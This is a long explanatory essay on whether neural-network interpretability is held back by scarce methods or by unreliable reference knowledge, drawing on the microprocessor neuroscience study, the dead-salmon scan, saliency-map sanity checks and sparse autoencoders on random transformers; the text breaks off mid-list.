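# Whether interpretability of neural networks is limited by scarce methods or by unreliable baseline knowledge

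## Ground truth and the two diagnoses

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, until the network does well at a task such as recognising cats in photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Engineers design the training process, but nobody writes the procedure that the trained network follows, and in most cases nobody knows what it is. Interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computation produces its outputs. People study this partly out of scientific curiosity and partly to predict how a network will behave on unfamiliar inputs, repair its faults, and detect dangerous behaviour that external testing might miss.

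Researchers have published many explanations of parts of networks, and later work has overturned a good number of them. There are two competing accounts of why. The first is that methods are scarce, and the available tools do not divide a network in the right places. The second is that baseline knowledge is unreliable. Baseline knowledge means the findings and reference cases that researchers treat as settled when they judge a method or a result. On this account, too much of it is wrong or untested, so nobody can tell a good method from a bad one. The first account implies that researchers should build more methods, while the second implies that they should work on reference cases first, because new methods will mostly add doubtful findings until the baseline is reliable. Much of the disagreement is about ground truth, an independently known correct answer about what a network computes, which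 researchers can use to check an explanation.

### Why the weights do not settle the matter

An interpretability claim assigns a role to some part of a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with 29 authors, describes two routes to such a claim. A researcher can break the network into components and work out what each one does, or start from a concept and look for the component that corresponds to it. Either route produces a statement like "these neurons detect whiskers, and the network recognises cats by their whiskers". This goes further than recording which photographs the network labels correctly, because it implies that the network will make errors if a cat's whiskers are hidden or if those neurons are disabled.

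Researchers can read every weight in a network, but that does not by itself settle whether the statement about whiskers is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) explain why in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing an information-processing machine: the goal of the computation, the algorithm and representations that achieve it, and the physical implementation. A neural network's implementation consists of matrix multiplications, and researchers know essentially everything about those. They can measure without error and repeat any experiment exactly. But the claim about whiskers concerns the algorithm, and no weight is labeled with its role in the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the algorithm's variables to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could test for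 them.

A description can be precise without being interpretable. A cat classifier's weights reproduce its every output, but no human can follow them. The description "this network classifies cats" is readable but explains almost nothing. A useful explanation lies somewhere between the two, where it is hard to check. Suppose one method indicates that the classifier relies on ears and whiskers, and another that it relies on eyes and tails. Both answers are readable, but to check them against the weights, someone would have to translate the weights into the same terms, which is what the methods were supposed to do. A sanity check can eliminate a method that returns the same answer for every network, but it can't show which of two methods that pass is right.

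Plausibility to a human reader is a poor basis for choosing between competing explanations of a network, because networks often rely on cues a person would not think of. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and others that identify a fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding it.

### The working vocabulary

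A language model is a network that predicts the next word of a text. Given "The capital of France is", for example, it might predict "Paris". The words pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another's, and neurons, which transform the information at one position. The activation of any of these parts is the number, or list of numbers, that it outputs on a given input.

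A feature is a property of the input that researchers think the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. If the activations at some layer shift along one fixed direction whenever a text is about France, a researcher may say the network has a France feature. Researchers can look for features with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. For example, a researcher might label a thousand sentences by whether each names a European country, then train a probe to predict the labels from the network's activations on those sentences. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it, so Sharkey and colleagues accept probes only as a source of hypotheses.

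A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it also learns:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here the d's are the dictionary's directions, and nearly all of the f's are zero on any one input. For the sentence about France, the nonzero terms might be for a France direction and a direction for questions about capitals. The dictionary usually has more directions than the activation has dimensions because, under the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions as long as few of them occur at once.

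A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers think carries out one behaviour. In this case, it might be a head that copies "France" to the last position and some neurons that turn it into "Paris". Researchers test such proposals by interfering with the network. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. If "Paris" becomes much less likely when the head's output is set to zero, the head was contributing to that answer. Activation patching replaces an activation on one input with its value from another and measures the effect on the output. For example, a researcher can run the model on "The capital of Italy is", save the head's activation, insert it into the run on France, and check whether the answer moves towards "Rome". Sharkey and colleagues point out that this procedure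 detects only what differs between the two sentences, not what they share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

An interchange intervention is activation patching used to test whether part of a network plays the role of a named variable in a proposed algorithm. For example, a researcher might hypothesize that a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, first computes S = a + b and then adds c. On the input 2, 3, 4, the network outputs 9. On the input 5, 1, 2, S would be 6. The researcher takes the activation thought to hold S in the second run and inserts it into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the output becomes 6 + 4 = 10. If that part of the network actually holds b + c, which is 3 in the second run, the output becomes 2 + 3 = 5.

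Faithfulness is how closely an explanation or circuit reproduces what the full network does. If the full model gives "Paris" a probability of 90 per cent, and the proposed circuit gives it 88 per cent with everything else ablated, the circuit is faithful on that sentence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate this behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations layer by layer. In the adding network, "add a and b first" and "add b and c first" give the same output on every possible input, so we can't use behavioural faithfulness to choose between them, even though at most one describes the order in which the network adds.

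### Where a reference answer can come from

To check an explanation, a researcher needs some answer to compare it with. There are four ways to get one.

Building a network by hand gives the most secure ground truth, because whoever sets the weights knows what they do. Software can now also compile a short program into the weights of a network that executes it exactly. The simplest version replaces the network with addition. If the inputs are 3, 0 and 5 and the output is 8, a method that divides credit for the output among the inputs should return 3, 0 and 5, and any difference shows where the method goes wrong. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test of this sort, in which Conmy and colleagues ran an automatic circuit-finding tool on a simple model that implemented a known algorithm. But training may spread a computation across many parts in ways no programmer would choose, so success on a built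 network is weak evidence that a method will work on a trained one.

Proof or exhaustive search can supply ground truth for small networks, even those not built to a known design. Ten yes-or-no inputs give 1,024 cases, and a researcher can run them all, or list every candidate explanation of a given kind and keep the ones that fit. Within those limits the result is certain, even when it is that several explanations fit equally well (called a failure of identifiability). These methods only work on toy networks because each added yes-or-no input doubles the number of cases, and fifty inputs give more than a quadrillion.

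In planting by training, the researcher trains an ordinary network to have a chosen behaviour, such as giving a wrong answer whenever a certain word appears, and then finds out whether a method can uncover it. Such a network is called a model organism, though Sharkey and colleagues use the phrase more widely, for any network that many groups study in depth, as biologists study the fruit fly. The researcher can confirm by testing that the behaviour is there, but the mechanism behind it remains uncertain because the network may have learned the behaviour in a way nobody intended. Some training techniques, based on interchange interventions, force a chosen algorithm into the network, but a network trained this way may not resemble the ones people use. Better engineering may ease this trade-off between knowing the algorithm and keeping the network realistic, though it is hard to see how it could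 remove it.

The last source of ground truth is earlier findings that researchers have accepted. Someone publishes an explanation of part of a real network, and later researchers use it as the answer key for new methods. For large networks trained in the usual way, there is often no other answer key. An accepted finding is only as reliable as its original evidence, and its errors affect every comparison that relies on it. If the published circuit left out a component, a better method that finds the component will score worse than one that misses it. Sharkey and colleagues think researchers in this field have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions, which makes such errors a real danger.

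All of this assumes that researchers can define exactly what they are looking for. Addition has an exact definition, but "a representation of a car" and "an intention to deceive" are much harder to define. Two people could agree on every measurement of a network and still disagree about whether it contains either one, in which case there is no ground truth for a method to recover. Sharkey and colleagues concede that even the feature, the field's central concept, has no satisfying formal definition.

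### Too few methods

Sharkey and colleagues make the fullest case for scarce methods. They divide the work into three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the description. They argue that decomposition is still unsolved and that this weakens the two later steps.

The obvious parts of a neural network are the wrong units for interpreting it. Single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things. Layers are too coarse, and some representations seem to span more than one. Older statistical techniques that look for patterns across neurons cannot find more directions than there are dimensions, which rules them out if the superposition hypothesis holds. SAEs avoid that limit, and when Sharkey and colleagues wrote, SAEs and related methods were the most popular tools for decomposing networks.

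Researchers nonetheless report many problems with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one point in the model with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million dictionary entries, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's computing budget. In GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, performance fell by 10 per cent with SAEs trained on data from a specific task and by 40 per cent with SAEs trained on general text. The reconstruction errors can be partly predicted from the activations, which suggests that SAEs miss structure and do not merely add noise. Rewarding sparsity can also distort the dictionary. A direction for "begins with e" may stop responding to "elephant" once a separate elephant direction exists, which makes its label inaccurate. The directions an SAE finds also depend on its training data. SAEs trained on chat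 transcripts have a good direction for refusing harmful requests, which those trained on general text usually lack. Even a perfect dictionary would describe the activations that enter and leave a mechanism without explaining the mechanism itself.

If this is right, better ground truth would reveal failures sooner but would not fix them. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that even fully automating current procedures would not produce satisfactory explanations. But their review also discusses poor validation at length and calls for benchmarks with known answers.

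### Too little reliable knowledge

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, blame how researchers form their beliefs. They argue that the field relies on intuition and attractive pictures, seldom states falsifiable hypotheses, and does not check its own methods. They base their case on two bodies of work that many people had taken seriously.

One is saliency maps, which colour the regions of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. A sound method ought to give identical maps for two networks that give identical outputs, but many of these methods do not. Some produce almost the same map for a null model, a copy of the network with randomised weights. In one experiment the maps did not improve people's predictions of what a network would do, and in another they improved them only slightly. Many of the methods pick out edges, as human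 eyes do, so the maps looked right whether or not they had anything to do with the network.

The other case is the selective neuron, one that responds strongly to a single class of input, such as cats. Researchers had found many, which made it plausible that networks depend on them, but the evidence from ablation was mixed. In some image networks, removing selective neurons did no more harm than removing unselective ones. A well-known "sentiment neuron" in a text model was nearly dispensable for detecting sentiment. In other language models, removing selective neurons did more harm. Leavitt and Morcos saw that ablation could not settle whether networks need selective neurons, because it removes a neuron from a network that had been trained with it. So in a separate study they added a penalty on selectivity to the training objective and trained networks with less of it. Those networks performed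 about as well, and in some cases better.

As Leavitt and Morcos say, this is a lesson about unverified intuition, but it supports the diagnosis of scarce methods nearly as well. The false belief survived because nobody had checked it, but no existing technique could have done so, and they had to invent one. In much of the dispute, it seems to me, both sides can cite the same episode as evidence.

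Another argument is based on comparing interpretability with the rest of machine learning. Researchers who claim to have a better image classifier must report its score on a public test, which quickly exposes bad ideas even when the reasoning behind them was careless. Interpretability has no equivalent test. Researchers mostly devise their own evaluations, so they can choose measures that suit their methods, and mistakes last until somebody devises a harder test. If this is right, evaluation is interpretability's central problem, and adding methods without improving evaluation would make matters worse. However, a public test needs reference answers, and every source of those has the limits described above. Some researchers avoid this difficulty by judging methods on their usefulness for a practical task.

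The complaint has persisted. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the field's standards as still evolving and cites renewed calls for claims that others can falsify and reproduce.

### How thermometers escaped the same circle

Researchers need methods to learn about networks, but they need knowledge of networks to test those methods. This circularity seems to leave them nowhere to start. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang studied a similar circularity in how people learned to measure heat before they had a theory of it.

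NYU lecture notes on the book describe someone who wants to measure a quantity X, here temperature, but cannot observe it directly. They infer it from something they can observe, Y, such as the height of a liquid in a tube. The inference needs a law that gives X as a function of Y. Testing that law requires values of both X and Y, but they have no values of X. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes the same problem in choosing the right liquid, which seemed to require the scale that the liquid was meant to provide.

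Makers set every thermometer to read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, but between those points the reading depended on the liquid inside. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26. Constructed networks are like the two fixed points because their answers are known in advance. An interpretability method can be exactly right on them and still be far off on all other networks.

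In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to produce known temperatures in the middle of the thermometer scale. He mixed hot and cold water in measured amounts, calculated what the temperature of the mixture should be, and compared the thermometers with the calculation. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, a mixture calculated to be at 40 read 38.6 on the mercury thermometer, which came closest, 33.7 on the alcohol thermometer and 19.2 on the water thermometer. But his calculated temperatures were only as reliable as the baseline assumption that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature, and John Dalton objected that nobody had established this.

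Henri Victor Regnault, working in the 1840s, required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test because the kind of glass affected the reading. When an air thermometer showed 350 degrees, one mercury thermometer showed 360.5 and another 354. Air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to roughly 340 degrees. Regnault thus ruled out mercury without knowing any true temperature in the disputed range. But agreement does not prove accuracy, and two types of thermometer could each have been consistent while disagreeing with the other.

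Chang calls the wider process epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast summarizes it, inquiry begins from an imperfect position and uses its own results to correct that starting point. People first ranked things as hotter or colder by touch. They then built crude instruments that mostly agreed with touch, came to trust the instruments over touch where the two conflicted, and used them to develop better ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Chang does not regard this circularity as vicious because each round makes theory and instruments fit together better, and the process looks unjustified only to someone who demands a starting point free of assumptions.

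Interpretability researchers could proceed in the same way, and unlike Regnault, they can build systems whose workings they know. But his test relied on the principle that a body has only one temperature at a time, so two conflicting readings cannot both be right. Whether a network has only one correct explanation is an open question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ideal explanation is unique. If they are wrong, disagreement between two methods need not count against either.

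### Three questions for each case

Chang's history makes it unlikely that either diagnosis holds for the whole field at all times. In a particular episode, though, one shortage may well have mattered more than the other. To find out which, it helps to ask whether anyone independently knew the correct answer, whether the existing methods found it, and whether a better method or a better reference would have changed the outcome.

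If the answer was known and competent use of the existing methods missed it, the methods were at fault. If researchers accepted a wrong answer that an available check would have exposed, the baseline was at fault. If several explanations survive every test, neither remedy may help until someone defines more exactly what would count as the right one. In the case of the selective neurons, nobody knew independently whether networks needed them, ablation could not decide it, and a new training method changed the outcome. That case therefore counts mainly as evidence of scarce methods, although the people who resolved it drew the opposite conclusion. Nine cases follow, beginning with a microprocessor, for which the correct answer was fully available because engineers had designed it.

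## Neuroscience methods tested on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists can record from thousands of neurons at once, but they have no correct account of a brain to check their conclusions against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied standard neuroscience analyses to a computer chip that engineers understand completely, to see whether the analyses would produce a correct account of it. They were following the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether his field's methods would enable a biologist to fix a radio.

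### The chip and its three behaviours

The chip is the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical version ran Atari's games console. The Visual6502 group had removed the casing from several of these chips, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and traced the connections between the transistors, which are switches controlled by voltage. The resulting wiring diagram contains 3,510 transistors that actively switch, and a simulation based on it is accurate enough to run the original games.

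Jonas and Kording used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each game starting up, with nobody playing, which produced more than 250 frames per game.

The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the contents of two registers, which each hold one byte. The arithmetic logic unit does the adding with a byte-wide adder made of one-bit adders. These are made of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Computer science undergraduates learn this description, and a successful analysis ought to lead towards it. The data were nearly ideal, since the simulation gives the state of every transistor at every moment without noise.

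### What each analysis returned

Jonas and Kording first analyzed only the chip's wiring. They used an algorithm that groups parts by their pattern of connections. It sorted the transistors around three registers into types, such as those that hold a stored bit and those that mostly invert a signal. The groups reflect real differences in wiring, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the grouping does not explain what the circuit computes.

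Next they ran an ablation experiment, disabling the transistors one at a time and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors in the last group implement simple functions, such as one-bit addition, that any program may use, although these results make them look specialised for particular games.

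A tuning curve shows how a neuron's firing rate varies with some property of what an animal sees or does. Jonas and Kording drew tuning curves for transistors by counting each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and plotting the rate against the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. The published figure shows five of them, and none is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that the tuning reflects different stages of the game. If the screen is dark while the program is doing a lot of arithmetic, a transistor in the adder will look tuned to darkness.

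They then examined correlations among 64 transistors during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs were barely correlated, yet the combined patterns across all 64 were very different from what independent transistors would produce. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in real neurons and often hope to learn from it how neurons interact, but in the chip it arises from simple logic.

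Many brain recordings capture the average activity of a region, not single cells. When Jonas and Kording averaged the switching within regions of the chip, they found rhythms that varied by region and had a spread of frequencies much like the brain's. Some neuroscientists take that kind of spectrum as evidence that a system keeps itself near the boundary between order and disorder. That explanation is implausible for a processor, whose rhythms are by-products of its computation.

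Granger causality uses such averages to infer which region influences which. It compares two predictions of a signal Y, one from Y's own past and one that also uses the past of another signal X:

Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + a₂Yₜ₋₂ + … + error

Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + a₂Yₜ₋₂ + … + b₁Xₜ₋₁ + b₂Xₜ₋₂ + … + error

X is said to Granger-cause Y if adding X's past values to Y's own reliably reduces the error in predicting Y. Jonas and Kording applied this test to five regions of the chip: two parts of the decoder, the status bits, the registers, and the accumulator, a register that holds results. The analysis correctly indicated that the decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator. But when the chip ran Donkey Kong, the analysis also indicated that one part of the decoder influences the other, although they work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the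 registers. Someone without the wiring diagram would have had no way to tell which results were correct.

The last analysis, dimensionality reduction, summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors as mixtures of six time-varying signals. Jonas and Kording chose six because it gave the most interpretable results, and they compared these signals with 25 known signals inside the chip. Two of the six followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed its switching between reading from memory and writing to it. They needed the list of known signals to identify these three. The findings are real, but they explain very little about how the chip decodes an instruction or adds two numbers.

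### A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs

The lesion results are the easiest to misread because they come from intervening on the chip, not just observing it. If disabling a transistor stops Donkey Kong but leaves the other two games running, readers may wrongly conclude that the transistor's function is specific to Donkey Kong.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Jonas and Kording disabled a transistor by forcing its input high, so that the switch stayed on. Suppose one such transistor is in the adder and, when stuck on, blocks the carry from the lowest binary digit to the next. The chip still adds 2 and 4 (010 and 100) correctly, because the lowest digits are both 0 and produce no carry. When it adds 3 and 1 (011 and 001), the lowest digits are both 1, the carry is lost, and the answer is 2 (010) instead of 4. The fault appears only when both numbers are odd. If Donkey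 Kong's start-up code adds two odd numbers to find a location in memory, it will use the wrong location and may never draw a picture. The other two games will be unaffected if they don't add two odd numbers while starting up.

The experiment correctly found that Donkey Kong needs this transistor in order to start and that the other two games do not. The error is to infer the transistor's function by comparing three programs on a single outcome. A fourth game might need it too, and Pitfall might crash a minute after it was recorded as unharmed. The chip also went on sale in 1975, before any of the three games existed, so the transistor cannot have been designed specifically for Donkey Kong.

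In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the mistake as confusing causal relevance with causal role. An ablation can show that a part matters to a behaviour, but several accounts of what the part does may predict the same effect. They propose stating the operation that the part supposedly performs, then working out what should change and what should stay the same. For example, if a transistor passes on the lowest carry, removing it should make the sum of two odd numbers 2 too low and leave all other sums correct. Testing this requires choosing which program the chip runs. Jonas and Kording used only the games because neuroscientists cannot run custom code on an animal, but they acknowledge that lesions would be far more informative with such control.

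### From the chip to neural networks

Jonas and Kording were writing about brains, but others have since put their question to language models, as in the essay *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* To carry the argument over to neural networks, one has to accept four premises:

1. Engineers know the correct account of the chip.
2. The standard analyses did not lead to that account, even with complete and noiseless data.
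3. Interpretability researchers rely on analyses of the same kinds.
4. Whatever made the analyses fail on the chip is also present in trained networks.

If all four are true, a plausible result from such an analysis is weak evidence that anyone has understood a network.

Few people would dispute that engineers understand the chip. The claim that the analyses failed needs some qualification, because Jonas and Kording call what they tested the "naïve use" of these methods. They looked only at games starting up, and their dimensionality reduction could detect only linear relationships. They showed that common practice was inadequate, but they did not show that the methods can never work.

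The comparison with interpretability methods is partly right. Ablating a neuron is much like disabling a transistor, and the search for selective neurons is a search for tuning curves. A sparse autoencoder resembles the dimensionality reduction because both rewrite activity as a sum of learned components. But researchers can do much more to a network than Jonas and Kording did to the chip. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah lists his advantages over a neuroscientist. He can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as he likes, read all the weights, edit connections, and study exactly the same network as his colleagues. Christopher Potts argues in Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that networks ought to be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

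Most of these advantages also applied to the chip. It was closed, deterministic and built by people, its wiring was known, and Jonas and Kording could record and disable every part of it, so that kind of access is not enough. The objection does succeed on experimental control, which is the important difference. Network researchers can choose their inputs freely and use activation patching, and the lesion experiment lacked these kinds of control.

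The remaining premise is the most doubtful, because a chip is designed and a network is trained. Jonas and Kording argue that most differences between a chip and a brain should make the chip easier to analyse. The chip has a clear architecture and one type of part, and it cannot shift functions to other parts after damage. However, Hu and colleagues cite evidence that when researchers ablate attention heads in a language model, later components partly compensate, by an amount that depends on the input. This makes ablations harder to interpret in a network than in the chip.

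But a test can also be unfair because it uses the wrong kind of system. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that a test system must not violate a method's assumptions. She prefers trained networks to the chip because, like brains, they process information in parallel through units that take weighted sums of their inputs. A tuning curve makes more sense for a unit whose output varies by degrees than for an on-off switch. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's. If it doesn't, we may learn little about the brain from the failure to find that hierarchy in the chip, and the same doubt applies to networks.

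A microprocessor also differs from a neural network in where task-specific information is stored. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's weights to a compiled program and its architecture to the machine that runs the program. On that analogy, Jonas and Kording were studying the machine. Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall in the code on its cartridge, so the chip contained nothing specific to either game for them to find. Training stores whatever is specific to a task in a network's weights, so part of a network could be dedicated to one behaviour. That is more plausible than a transistor dedicated to Donkey Kong, though an ablation would still not prove it.

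The chip is thus a poor guide to how often these methods fail on networks, but it does show that they can produce orderly, familiar-looking results while revealing little about how a system works. The selective neurons that Leavitt and Morcos discussed are evidence that this also happens in trained networks.

### Better methods on the same chip

Jonas and Kording suggested that other researchers use the chip as a test bed, and some have done so. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) lists the simulated 6502 among the data sets for testing methods that infer causes from observations.

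In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) trained a network to judge, from ordinary recordings of two of the chip's transistors, whether one affects the other. To get the correct answers for training, they disturbed each distinct transistor in 320 stretches of the simulation and noted which others changed within half a clock tick. They had to do this even though the chip has a complete wiring diagram, because the diagram shows which transistors connect but not which one drives the other. Causal pairs are rare, around 300 out of 36,000 in one stretch, so they scored each method by average precision, on which a perfect ranking gets 1 and random guessing gets roughly the proportion of causal pairs. On Donkey Kong, using transistors not seen in training, the network scored 0.48, while Granger causality and correlation both scored 0.13. The network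 did about as well on the other two games, which it had not been trained on.

This is a large improvement, and it came from both a better method and better reference knowledge, since the network could not have learned without labelled pairs. No such labels exist for most brains. The result is only a map of which transistors affect which, and it doesn't show which transistors form an adder or a register. The map is also unstable. One transistor affected many others at one moment but hardly any at two earlier moments.

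Hardware engineers do recover adders and registers from a chip's wiring. *SoK* (2026), a survey of hardware reverse engineering, describes the usual procedure, which is to divide the circuit into groups of gates and then match the groups against known structures. The open-source tool described in *HAL* (2025) can pick out registers, additions and counters from unlabelled gates. In *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (2023), a program that looks for chains of carries, like those in the odd-number example, found the arithmetic logic unit of a simple 8-bit processor. Across all the test circuits, it matched only 29 per cent of the modules it found to a known operation. These tools are far from complete, but their results are much closer to the textbook description than anything the neuroscience methods produced.

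The engineers succeed largely because they already know what a chip is likely to contain. Jonas and Kording similarly say that they could have searched for adders if they had known the processor had them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) goes further, concluding that the study had enough data but lacked a prior theory of which structures perform which roles. Researchers have no comparable catalogue of parts for neural networks.

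### Which shortage it was

The correct description of the chip was already known, and the existing methods did not recover it. By the test set out earlier, the methods were at fault. A more detailed description would not have changed any tuning curve or lesion count, but controlling the chip's program or using a procedure that looks for adders could have changed the outcome.

The failure came to light only because the chip's wiring diagram was known, which supports blaming unreliable knowledge. All the analyses gave results of a kind that neuroscientists publish about brains, and without the diagram the 186 transistors might have been reported as specialised for particular games. But this argument somewhat overstates what a researcher needs. Lindsay points out that knowing the answer in advance can also mislead, because researchers may credit a method with a discovery that they steered it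 towards. She proposes checking each finding by testing a prediction that follows from it. Anyone who thought a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong could have disabled it and run a few dozen other programs. Some would probably have failed, which would have disproved the idea without the wiring diagram. Working out what the transistor does would still have required the concept of an adder.

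## Explanations obtained from untrained networks

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) describe putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showing it photographs of people in social situations, and asking it what emotion each person was feeling. They then ran a standard analysis, which divides the scanned volume into small cubes called voxels and tests whether the signal in each differs between viewing photographs and resting. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the threshold for significance, and several of these formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

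These positives were false and arose because the analysis ran so many tests. A test at the 5 per cent level gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is nothing to find. Suppose a researcher looks for ten patterns of activity in each of a network's 12 layers, 120 tests in all. If none of the patterns means anything, about 120 × 0.05 = 6 of them will still look significant. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or 99.8 per cent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0004. Bennett and colleagues used two corrections better suited to brain scans, one that limits the chance of any false positive and one that limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. No voxel in the salmon was significant under either correction.

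In the journal article that followed, Bennett and colleagues point out that every major software package for brain imaging already included these corrections. Many neuroscientists still did not use them. Only 193 of 260 relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used one, and at one conference poster session only 9 of 42 researchers had.

The salmon served as a null model because everyone knew it lacked the mechanism in question. In interpretability, the usual null model is a network with random weights. If a method gives much the same explanation for a random network as for a trained one, the explanation cannot be about what training produced.

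### Saliency maps from randomized classifiers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied this test to the maps that Leavitt and Morcos later criticised. The basic saliency map is a gradient. For each pixel, it shows how much the network's score for a class would change if that pixel changed slightly. Other methods modify this calculation. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, which produces cleaner pictures. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value. Integrated gradients does something similar, but with the gradient averaged over a series of images between a blank one and the real one. Grad-CAM uses the gradient at a late layer and produces a coarser map.

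The main test used Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. Adebayo and colleagues computed maps for the trained network, then replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers and computed the maps again. They continued towards the input in 17 stages until no learned weights were left. At each stage they measured how similar the new map was to the original, for example by comparing how the two ranked the pixels.

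The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, hardly changed at any stage. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several stages of randomization, but the pattern of positive and negative values soon bore no relation to the original.

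A network with two input pixels and no hidden layers shows how an explanation can look similar after the weights are randomized. Let its score be S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so the gradient map is (w₁, w₂). Suppose the weights are 3 and −1, the first pixel is black (0) and the second is bright (5). The gradient map is (3, −1), and gradient-times-input gives (0, −5). If random weights of −2 and 4 replace the originals, the gradient map changes completely, to (−2, 4), and gradient-times-input becomes (0, 20). The sign has changed, but the bright pixel still stands out and the black one is still blank. For a white digit on a black background, gradient-times-input will show the digit whatever the weights are.

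Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit in each image as relevant. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds sharp changes in brightness without a network.

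Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the test. If an image contains only a digit, a sound method should highlight the digit for a trained network and may reasonably highlight it for a random one too, in which case the two maps will be similar. They therefore designed tasks in which only part of the image matters. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the label. In their example maps, guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both halves for a random one. The plain gradient did the same, so the test gave no reason to prefer it to guided backpropagation.

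This shows that guided backpropagation is somewhat sensitive to what a network has learned. That sensitivity is less useful for ordinary photographs, where the map would look nearly the same if the network had learned nothing. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, and their main worry is that passing the test means too little.

The result has held up reasonably well for the other methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified is sensitive to randomization. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) criticizes randomizing from the output downwards, but researchers still routinely use this procedure to check new maps, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*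 (2025).

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A transformer is the layered design of attention heads and neurons that most language models use. It divides text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations at many layers of the Pythia models, a family of transformers with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights.

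They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first replaced every weight with random numbers, scaled to match the trained weights. The second did the same but kept the trained embeddings. The third was the model before any training. They also built a control they expected to fail. It kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise, so the network received a different input for the word "black" each time it appeared.

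An SAE's dictionary can contain tens of thousands of directions, too many for people to label, so researchers use a language model to write the labels and to grade them. It reads passages in which a direction is strongly active and writes an explanation, such as "the color black". There are three common ways to score the explanation:

- In simulation scoring, a language model uses the explanation to predict the direction's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
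- In detection scoring, it picks out the passages that contain tokens on which the direction is active.
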